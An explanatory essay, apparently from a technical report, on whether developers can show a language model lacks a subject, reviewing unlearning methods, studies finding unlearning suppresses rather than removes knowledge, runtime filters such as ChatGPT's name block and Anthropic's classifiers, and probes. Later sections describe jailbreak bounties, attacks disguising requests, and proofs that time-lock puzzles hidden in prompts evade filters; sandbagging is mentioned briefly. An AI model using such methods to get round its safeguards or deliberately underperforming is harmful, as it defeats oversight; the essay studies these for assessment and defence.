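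The line of code that applies the mask does not by itself show which text changed which weights. An optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients can change a weight even when its current gradient is zero. GRAM handles this by managing the updates for each group of weights separately. Large training runs also add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, and if those batches have different labels, a module can receive gradients from text the rule should have kept from it. Changing how the program handled this in a GRAM model with 200 million weights raised the ratio for retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio for removed subjects stayed at about 0.7. Roland and colleagues consider the opposite error, in which target text reaches the common weights, largely harmless because their rule lets some of it through anyway. But that error would undermine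 a developer's claim that no medical text had ever changed those weights.

If the program passes every check, the inspector could certify that text labeled as medical directly changed only the reserved weights, and that the developer has deleted them. Measurements would still be needed to find out how much medical text was mislabeled, how much medicine the common weights learned from that text or from biology, and how much training would bring the rest back. The results could differ for another subject, another classifier or a larger model, even if the code stayed the same.

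## Restrictions added by further training after the content has been learned

Data filters and gradient masks work only if the developer puts them in place before pretraining starts. Most existing models were trained without either, so a developer who wants one of them to lack medical knowledge starts with weights that already contain much of it. Training a new model on filtered data would cost about as much as training the old one did, while further training on a small, chosen set of examples costs far less. Developers use this further training either to make a model decline medical questions (refusal training) or to remove its medical knowledge (unlearning).

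### Declining and forgetting

Refusal training applies the ordinary loss to the polite refusals that the developer has written after medical questions:

L(w) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(rₜ | q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁ ; w)

Here q is the question and the r's are the T tokens of the refusal. The formula does not include the correct answer. Training makes a reply to "How much metformin should I take?" more likely to open with "I'm sorry", and since the probabilities at that position add up to 1, every other opening becomes less likely. If the reply opens some other way, the model continues it using the same weights, and nothing in the training removed knowledge of pharmacology from them. A developer that has done only this can claim only that the model refuses such questions.

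The goal of unlearning is for the content to be absent from the model, judged by comparison with a reference model. Nobody has a formula for "knowledge of medicine", so a training program cannot minimise it directly. Unlearning methods instead minimise a measurable quantity, and they differ in which one they use.

### What the unlearning objectives ask for

The simplest choice is to reverse the sign of the training loss. *Gradient ascent* on a set of medical texts D_f (the forget set), usually combined with ordinary training on other texts D_r (the retain set), minimises

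L(w) = −L(w; D_f) + α · L(w; D_r)

L(w; D) is the average next-token loss on the texts in D. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the medical texts badly, the second term rewards it for still predicting everything else well, and α sets the balance between them. Glarou and Jaggi used the same sign reversal throughout pretraining, whereas here the model has already learned the subject.

The first term has no lower bound. If the model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.9 after "Insulin lowers blood", the loss on that token is 0.11. At a probability of one in a thousand the loss is 6.9, and at one in a million it is 13.8, yet raising it further still improves the objective. The updates therefore keep changing weights that the model also uses for cookery and football, long after anyone would have called the sentence forgotten.

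*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, puts a stop to this by comparing the model with its own earlier state:

L(w) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p(y | q; w) / p(y | q; w₀))^β)

The average runs over questions q and answers y in the forget set, w₀ denotes the weights before unlearning, and β controls how sharply the objective changes with the ratio. Once an answer is much less probable than it was before unlearning, the ratio and the logarithm are both close to 0, and the objective does little to lower the answer's probability further. SimNPO is a simplified variant.

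RMU, which stands for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on activations instead of predictions. Li and colleagues proposed it together with the WMDP benchmark. It picks one layer of the network and minimises

L(w) = average over D_f of ‖h(t; w) − c·u‖² + α · average over D_r of ‖h(t; w) − h(t; w₀)‖²

where h(t; w) is the list of activations at that layer when the model processes token t, and h(t; w₀) is the corresponding list in the original model. The direction u is random, the program draws it once, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first term pulls the activations of every medical token towards the same meaningless point. The second holds the activations of all other text where they were.

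Suppose the layer had only two activations, and the original model gave (2, 1) for "insulin", (3, −1) for "aspirin" and (−1, 3) for "train". With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 20, the target is (12, 16). After successful training, the layer gives about (12, 16) for both "insulin" and "aspirin", so the later layers cannot distinguish them, while "train" stays near (−1, 3).

RMU can bring WMDP scores down to about the level of guessing. But Li and colleagues change only the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it, so whatever the rest of the network held about medicine is still there. A few neurons that detect medical text and add a large fixed vector to its activations could meet the training objective as well as removing facts would. Gradient ascent and NPO have a similar weakness because their objectives depend only on the final probabilities, which a change just before the output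 can lower.

### Teaching back half of the facts

A poor score after unlearning therefore does not show that the facts were removed from the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger proposed the remedy mentioned earlier, which is to fine-tune the model on half of a list of unrelated facts and test it on the other half.

For medicine, the list might be the years in which regulators approved 200 unrelated drugs. An examiner confirms that the original model knows most of them, runs the unlearning method on all 200, fine-tunes the resulting model on 100, and asks it about the remaining 100. The fine-tuning should get the model to try to answer questions of this kind. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay on the same test, argues that if the information has gone and the facts are independent,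 accuracy on the remaining 100 should stay low.

The argument can also be written in the terms used earlier for filtering. Let A be the answers in the taught half, B those in the untaught half, W the weights after unlearning, and W′ the weights after the fine-tuning. The program computes W′ from W and A, with some randomness that has nothing to do with the facts, so

I(B; W′) ≤ I(B; A) + I(B; W | A)

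The first term on the right is zero, because the approval year of one drug gives no information about that of an unrelated drug. Any information the final model has about B must therefore come from the second term, which is the information about B that remained in the weights after unlearning. If the unlearning had worked, the second term would also be zero, and the model's answers about B would be no better than guesses.

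Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning restored accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning data to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. If the original model had answered 80 of the 100 held-out questions correctly, the recovered model would answer about 70. With four options per question, guessing would get about 25 right, and luck would rarely shift that by more than 8 or 9. The 88 percent figure slightly overstates the recovery, since a model that only guessed would still reach 31 percent of the original accuracy. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the recovery in this example is about 82 percent, which is still much too large to explain unless the weights had kept most of the facts.

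The result applies to facts that the models had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger also caution that unlearning may look more robust than it is in tests that first teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. Many benchmarks do this with invented facts, which are convenient for experimenters.

Unlike tests that search for a question the model will answer, this one does not depend on the examiner's skill at writing prompts. According to the essay, it should also be fairly robust to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, because the fine-tuning rewards correct answers to exactly the type of question used in the test.

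This test has two limits for a developer who wants to show that a model's medical knowledge is gone. First, the facts must be independent, so an examiner can test only approval years, brand names and trial sizes, which reveal little about whether the model can diagnose anything. Second, a large recovery shows that the facts were present, but a small one might mean only that this round of fine-tuning failed to recover them.

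### What changed inside 23 models

Deeb and Roger showed that the information survives the training, but not where in the model the training blocks access to it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) investigated this question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined public open-weight models that other researchers had trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

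The news site Infobae counts 23 such models in the study. The test was the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the unlearned models answered in the usual way, by picking a letter, their accuracy fell towards 25 percent, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

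Some of that could be guesswork, because a model without security knowledge might still choose the right answer if it sounds the most natural. Testing such a model as a reference would show how often this happens. The closest comparison is the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested on biology, which fell to about chance when scored on answer texts. The subject and models were different, but the result suggests that guessing does not account for much.

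The other nine models had not necessarily lost the knowledge. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, reports that after unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer came first only 32 to 47 percent of the time. On cybersecurity questions, the unlearning had shifted these models' activations in one consistent direction. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled that shift, the figure rose to between 72 and 84 percent. If the count of 14 used the same measure, these models would have been among the nine, and 14 is a minimum for the number that retained the knowledge.

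Shone and Dunlap found that the models failed in two ways. The methods with the best scores on the standard test work like a *backdoor*, a hidden response that a particular kind of input sets off. After unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text and stay inactive on other text. Their output is irrelevant to the question and disrupts the calculation of the answer. RMU's objective comes close to specifying such a mechanism, because it sets a large meaningless target for one subject and penalizes disturbing any other.

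Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method intended to withstand later fine-tuning) produced the other pattern, in which the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. This suppression is much less selective. According to 新智元, the neurons responsible were already active on all kinds of text, and unlearning made them 3 to 50 times stronger, or several hundred times with TAR, so performance on other subjects also suffered.

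The best evidence that further training hides content rather than removing it comes from undoing a small part of that training. Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen of the altered neurons to their earlier state, and correct answers that had been pushed down ranked first again. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This method is no use to an attacker, since anyone who has the neurons' earlier state already has the original model. But the diagnosis is hard to dispute, because a few dozen neurons could not have contained the answers to all those questions and so must have been blocking answers stored elsewhere.

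In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 gives the range as 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When Shone and Dunlap disrupted the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another celebrated Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. A developer who removed medical facts this way might end up with a model that confidently gives the dose of a related drug instead.

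The same neuron can also help produce facts from unrelated subjects. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" to answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove some hacking knowledge would presumably also remove a little of the model's knowledge of the Bible.

The benchmark also favors methods with a trigger. The developer trains on a forget set of cybersecurity texts, but the benchmark asks about cybersecurity in general, including facts that those texts never mention. A method that erased only the facts in its forget set would therefore get a lower unlearning score than one that makes the model do badly on anything resembling cybersecurity. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap acknowledge that a technique that truly removed the dangerous information might not do well on today's tests. They doubt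 that a trained model can fully forget security knowledge absent from the forget set, and suggest separating such knowledge during the original training, as gradient routing tries to do.

The study covered public research models and none of Anthropic's commercial systems. It measured whether the models favoured correct answers, not whether they could help anyone carry out an attack. The first measure is the relevant one for a claim that a model lacks particular knowledge.

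Suppressed content can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers compress models to make them smaller and cheaper to run, and this ordinary step can undo the suppression. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* examines this effect.

### Asking about invented authors

Many people can only ask a model questions, and cannot fine-tune it or access its neurons. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much questions alone can reveal. They used a benchmark called TOFU, which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and fine-tuned a Llama model with about 3 billion weights on all 4,000 answers. Because the authors are fictitious, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. The researchers then applied unlearning methods to make the model forget two of the authors, or 40 answers.

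The standard measure of unlearning on TOFU is Forget Quality, which compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the other authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference in how the two models rate correct and incorrect answers. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference, but a test with only 40 questions can miss a real one.

A second language model then reworded each question in eight general styles, revising its attempts when they failed. A third, trained as a judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any reply that scored above 0.2 counted as a leak.

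| Method | Forget Quality | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

AltPO lowers the probability of the true answer and raises the probability of plausible alternatives. By these numbers, unlearning barely helped. Microsoft Research's own account of the work, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

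The leak rates need some caution, however. The table compares them with the rate for a model that had learned about the authors and not unlearned them, but doesn't show how often a model never trained on them would appear to "leak". That rate may be well above zero. The paper's main example is an exact recovery of the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model could guess the answer, Kuwait City, from the name. When a person checked ten of the judge's decisions, three were wrong, and in two of these the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. Ten decisions are too few to use for correcting the totals.

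Leaks under different unlearning methods were only weakly correlated across questions (−0.02 to 0.29), which is evidence against guessing as the whole explanation. An easy guess should be easy for every version of the model, so the same questions should leak under every method. However, random variation in the attacks and the judging could also have weakened the correlations.

Direct questions produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5 percent of cases, while multiple-choice versions produced them in 45 to 70 percent. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in 2.95 percent of cases, but Gupta and colleagues measured these by counting words shared with the reference answer, and warn that this figure is not equivalent to the others. The rates of exactly zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese may partly reflect their different scripts.

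Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods that leave the weights unchanged and only add something to the prompt, such as a deliberately wrong answer to the question. Such methods cannot show that the model lacks the content, and these two also soon failed to stop the model from revealing it. At 20 authors, their Forget Quality was 0.006 or lower.

The study gives no leak rate for the reference model, so it is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that content stayed in the weights. It does undermine the Forget Quality score, because SimNPO scored almost perfectly while three quarters of its replies still counted as leaks. The facts had also been added recently by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts make unlearning look more effective than it is.

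### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

All of these methods keep most of the model's old weights, which held the content. A developer can discard those weights by training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. This process is called *distillation*. The new network, the student, is not trained on any medical texts and inherits none of the old weights. As with filtered data, its weights can contain no more information about a subject than its training material does, so the student can learn no more about medicine than the outputs reveal. Unlearning is comparatively good at keeping content out of a model's outputs, and distillation uses this to limit what the student's weights can contain.

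Experiments on small models support the idea. In an idealised case, researchers trained a model that knew the target content to imitate a reference model that had never learned it. Its outputs came to match the reference model's closely, but a short round of fine-tuning restored the old ability. A randomly initialised network trained to imitate the same outputs relearned the content slowly, in some tests almost as slowly as the reference model. The difference came from the starting weights, as it did in the experiments on subliminal learning. A variant that needs less compute only partly randomises the old weights before imitation, but the removal is somewhat less durable.

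Distillation does not repair poor unlearning, because the student can learn whatever the unlearned model's outputs still reveal. In 14 of Shone and Dunlap's 23 models, the output probabilities still favoured the correct answers, and a student trained on those probabilities could learn the same preference. Training the student only on the text that the unlearned model writes would reveal less, but the student would probably learn more slowly. Because the student has to learn everything the developer wants to keep, distillation also takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning, which makes training a new model on filtered data a serious alternative.

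Other researchers are trying to make the removal more precise. They estimate which part of a dangerous text's training update is shared with ordinary text, and apply only the rest. They hope that training can then remove the target content much more aggressively without damaging the model's other knowledge, and some developers of these methods claim that the removal survives attempts to teach the model the content again. However, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting, and no standard benchmark in which an adversary has the weights and adapts to the method in use.

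A single test can fail to recover content that a model still holds. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that an intervention on the models' activations raised scores on the forgotten material for some unlearning methods, but produced no confirmed recovery for two others, GradDiff and NPO-ILU. These two may have removed the content, but in GradDiff's case the intervention may instead have missed it. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set, and Shone and Dunlap found that gradient ascent left models still computing the answer and suppressing it near the output.

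## Filters that act while the model is running

A developer that cannot get medicine out of a model's weights can still try to stop it from reaching users. A *runtime filter* is a separate check on the model's inputs, outputs or activations while the model runs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write such a check as a function. If P is the set of texts that the developer permits, then

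f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise

where x′ is a permitted substitute such as "I am unable to answer". Filters differ in how they decide whether a text belongs to P.

A string check is entirely hard-coded, while a trained classifier applies a hard-coded cut-off to a learned score. A filter on activations does the same, but its score comes from a probe. The developer has to train the probe for one particular model, and it works only if that model encodes the content the filter is meant to detect. A developer that relies on a medical probe therefore cannot also claim that no state of the model represents medicine.

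### The names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the app displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media described the same error for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Willison (2024), a programmer who summarised Ars Technica's reporting on his blog, also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

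OpenAI confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer". According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters, the company added that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. That statement does not describe the mechanism. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT Can Cause Other Problems* (2024), which also summarises Ars Technica, attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter. In a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards said the filter dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false claims. Techdirt disputed that anyone knew why each name was on the list, but the behaviour fits a string check well, because the error appeared consistently, whatever the user was asking about.

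The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software sends text to its models. Willison describes the API as "entirely unaffected". The check therefore belonged to the consumer app, and the error carried no information about the weights behind it:

P(error | the model knows about the person) ÷ P(error | the model knows nothing) = 1

The app would have stopped at Turley's name whether or not the model knew anything about him, since the model could copy the name from the question. OpenAI soon lifted the block on "David Mayer". Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT then called the name relatively common and asked for more context, while the other five names still produced errors. The new answer does not show that the model knew anything about a particular David Mayer either.

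Turley's case shows why a developer might still want a string check. He wrote that ChatGPT had invented a harassment accusation against him and cited a newspaper article that never existed. If no document contained the accusation, deleting documents could not have removed it. Blocking his name stopped the app from repeating the accusation, but also from saying anything true about him or anyone else called Jonathan Turley.

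Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. Techdirt infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. ZME Science was more cautious, because many other people have presumably made such requests without having their names blocked. If Techdirt is right, Scorza asked for his data to be deleted and OpenAI only stopped one product from outputting his name.

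### DeepSeek's R1 outside its app

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its reasoning model R1 through an app and as downloadable weights. Someone who asks the app about a sensitive subject and gets an apology cannot usually tell whether the model wrote the apology or a filter inserted it. An answer that starts to appear and then vanishes would indicate a filter, because a model cannot delete text it has already produced. The downloaded weights come without DeepSeek's runtime filters, so any refusal has to come from the model.

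In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) audited downloaded weights in this way. They did not test DeepSeek's app, so their results cannot show what the company withholds there. The model they audited was a 70-billion-weight version of R1 built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, not the full R1, which has 671 billion weights.

The researchers wanted to list every topic a model refuses to discuss, without guessing the topics beforehand. Their program wrote the opening words of a list of forbidden topics and let the model continue it. It then made six requests about each new topic, counted the topic as refused if the model declined at least three, and used the refused topics to search for more. They first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose refusal training data is public. By their breakdown, the program found 30 of the 36 topics in that data, and simply asking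 the model found 28. The model may therefore still refuse a topic that is missing from such a list.

The DeepSeek model declined to discuss Taiwan, Tibet, protests, the Chinese political system and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Asking it directly for its forbidden topics had not revealed these. Llama, the model it was made from, answered questions about them. But the DeepSeek model still had the knowledge. When the researchers supplied the first few words of its reasoning, it described the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests in detail. Both models also refused some requests for medical advice, which does not show that they had never learned any medicine.

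DeepSeek's R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in one sample it left the reasoning blank in 96 percent of its refusals. There was no filter, so blank reasoning does not show that a filter intervened. R1 also left the reasoning blank before short harmless answers and before long answers that repeated official Chinese positions. Only 60 percent of the blanks came with a refusal.

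The company Perplexity had fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model to remove the censorship. Rager and colleagues found that this version refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics when its weights were stored with 16 bits each, but refused all ten when they were compressed to 8 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed version while its API ran the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Rager and colleagues conclude that an audit has to examine the exact version that users get.

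### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A list of words works for names, but people can ask for a dangerous procedure in too many ways for a list to cover. Anthropic instead trains classifiers to recognise such requests and the answers to them. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers wrote a "constitution" that describes harmful and permitted kinds of content, and used it to generate artificial training examples. One classifier read the user's input, and another read the output as the model produced it and could stop a reply partway through. This system refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and increased the computation required by about 23 percent.

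Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the classifier system after testers got past the original design. The original classifier checked replies without the question and missed some harmful ones, so the new one checks each reply together with the conversation before it. This increased the computation needed by half. To reduce it, the researchers added a first stage that uses little computation, screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious.

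In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the activations of the model being guarded, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model, and the program then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

In earlier tests, such a combination did better than either classifier alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

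Anthropic tested each system by offering bounties to anyone who found a single method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
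|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the refusal rate improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent published for the older design in 2025, though their own version of that design had a rate of only 0.073 percent.

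The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. If it had been as easy to break as the first system in the table, the testers should have found about 198 × 0.0187, or 3.7, vulnerabilities, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the attempts as independent, whereas testers build on what they tried before.

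In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. The bounty testers also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but expert testers outside the bounty programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A failure to find a method can therefore reflect the testers' abilities as well as the filter's strength.

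These error rates would not carry over to medicine, because far more people ask Claude about their health than about nerve agents. A weapons filter can let nearly all traffic through, but a medical filter would have to block every health question while still allowing questions about biology, cooking or sport.

### Why no filter can catch everything

Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering by meaning has limits that better training cannot remove. Their first argument is that no filter can reliably separate harmless programs from malicious ones, because Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers, although detecting malware is difficult in practice too.

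Their second argument applies to ordinary text of limited length, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user asks for.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.
- The filter does not know which codes the user has.

If a filter forbids the sentence "Insulin lowers blood sugar", it must also forbid an otherwise permitted sentence such as "The train leaves at noon", because some code turns the first into the second and the user might have that code. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

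The proof is valid, but its standard is very strict: a filter fails if it passes anything that could conceivably be a coded message. A user whose code book pairs the train sentence with the insulin sentence also already has the insulin sentence and doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a real attacker usually would not know the answer in advance and would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text tends to look like gibberish, which a developer could block, although this would mean refusing some legitimate requests.

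They also describe a solution, which is to let the system produce only texts from an approved list. A railway company's assistant that chooses among 500 approved sentences about trains will never state a dose of metformin, even if its weights encode one. The restriction guarantees this, but it removes most of what makes a language model useful. Under a looser restriction, a user can still collect harmless pieces of the blocked content in separate conversations and assemble them, if the user knows how they fit together.

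Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion through cryptography. They assume that the filter on prompts is much faster than the model, since a developer with an equally powerful filter could use that instead of the model. They also assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to make but take a long computation to solve. The best-known kind asks for

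r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder on division by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes. Suppose that n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. The five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2⁵ by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves 12, and 2¹² also leaves 4 on division by 33. With large primes and an enormous t, the shortcut remains fast, but everyone else has to do all the squarings in order.

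Ball and colleagues prove that a request locked in such a puzzle can be hidden inside an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter has too little time to solve it and cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

Such models exist according to the theorem, and the proof constructs one that searches its prompts for puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. This is a good reason not to assume that a filter is safe, but it does not show that any model in use can defeat its filter in this way. The theorem also does not cover filters like Anthropic's probe, because it assumes that the filter cannot see the model's internals,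 and a probe reads activations that the model computes while working on the puzzle.

A second theorem covers filters on outputs, including those that run for longer than the model. It depends on the harm being hard to recognise, and Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build where harm is obvious. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Most statements of a drug dose are much easier to spot.

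None of these results measures how often a filter will fail. Most people who want to know about metformin ask in plain words, and a decent classifier will catch their requests. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other. The researchers worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring reduce risks that nobody can eliminate.

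### What a developer can claim for a filter

A filter can support a claim that a system does not output particular content if the developer specifies the system and the conditions. For example, evidence can support the claim "In our app, with this version of the filter, paid testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious failure." That claim does not cover the API if the filter does not run there, or a compressed version that nobody tested. It no longer holds once someone can run the weights without the filter.

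A filter's success is not evidence that the model lacks the content. Siddiqui and colleagues call such controls "conditional mediation", and they consider it an unsolved problem to certify that a capability is absent rather than just not displayed. A developer who believes that a model has no medical knowledge should be willing to switch off the medical filter and let an examiner question the model directly. If the model then answers correctly, the filter was blocking knowledge the model had. If it fails, the evidence for absence comes from the examination, which has the weaknesses of any test that relies on a model's answers.

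## What interpretability tools can show about absent content

Questioning a model directly, even with its filters switched off, reveals only its answers. Interpretability tools let an examiner inspect its activations and weights, but they are much better at showing that a model has medical knowledge than that it lacks it. If an examiner reads the usual dose of metformin out of a model's activations without having supplied it, the model holds that dose. Finding nothing could mean that the model lacks the dose or that the tool is too weak to find it.

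The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how often the tool succeeds when there is something to find. Call that probability s, and let f be the probability that the tool reports the content in a model that lacks it. When a search finds nothing, the odds that the model holds the content change as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Suppose the examiner starts with even odds that the model holds the content. Let s, the chance that a search finds content the model holds, be 0.6, and let f, the chance of a false positive, be 0.05. An unsuccessful search still leaves a 30 percent chance that the model holds the content, while a successful one raises the chance to 92 percent. If s were 0.95, an unsuccessful search would lower the chance to 5 percent. But researchers can measure s only on models known to hold the content. To estimate it for a restricted model, they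 would need models that still hold the content after training has suppressed it, since suppressed content may be much harder to find.

### How a probe works, and how it can mislead

Suppose an examiner uses a probe to find out whether a model encodes which drugs lower blood sugar. The examiner collects sentences that name drugs, such as "The pharmacist handed her the metformin", and labels each one by whether the drug lowers blood sugar. The model processes the sentences with its weights fixed, and a program records the activations h at the drug's name in one layer. A linear probe turns these activations into a probability:

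p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's own numbers, a and b, until p is high for the drugs that lower blood sugar and low for the others. For example, if h = (2, 0.5), a = (1, −2) and b = 0, then a·h + b is 1 and p is about 0.73. The examiner then tests the probe on new sentences.

A score near chance shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this data, could not predict the property from this layer. Another layer might encode the property, or the same layer might encode it in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can detect.

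A high score can also mislead, because the probe may have learned the answers from its own training data. Activations usually identify the word the model is processing, so a large enough probe can memorise that "metformin" goes with "yes" and "aspirin" with "no", even if the model holds no information about what either drug does.

Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) a way to check whether a probe is memorising labels itself. They studied probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels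 minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real labels. But the network with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on meaningless labels, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

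*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such baselines but criticises this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best way to do the control task is pure memorisation, so it is a different kind of problem from the one it is supposed to calibrate.

That objection matters less for the drug example, since a drug either lowers blood sugar or does not, whatever sentence it appears in. The examiner can also rule out memorisation by testing the probe on drugs it was not trained on. Even then, the probe might learn a rule that the model does not use. The names of several diabetes drugs end in "-gliptin", and a probe that picks up the spelling from the activations could classify a new one correctly. The best check is to train the same probe on a reference model that had no medical training.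 Only the difference between the two scores would count as evidence of medical knowledge.

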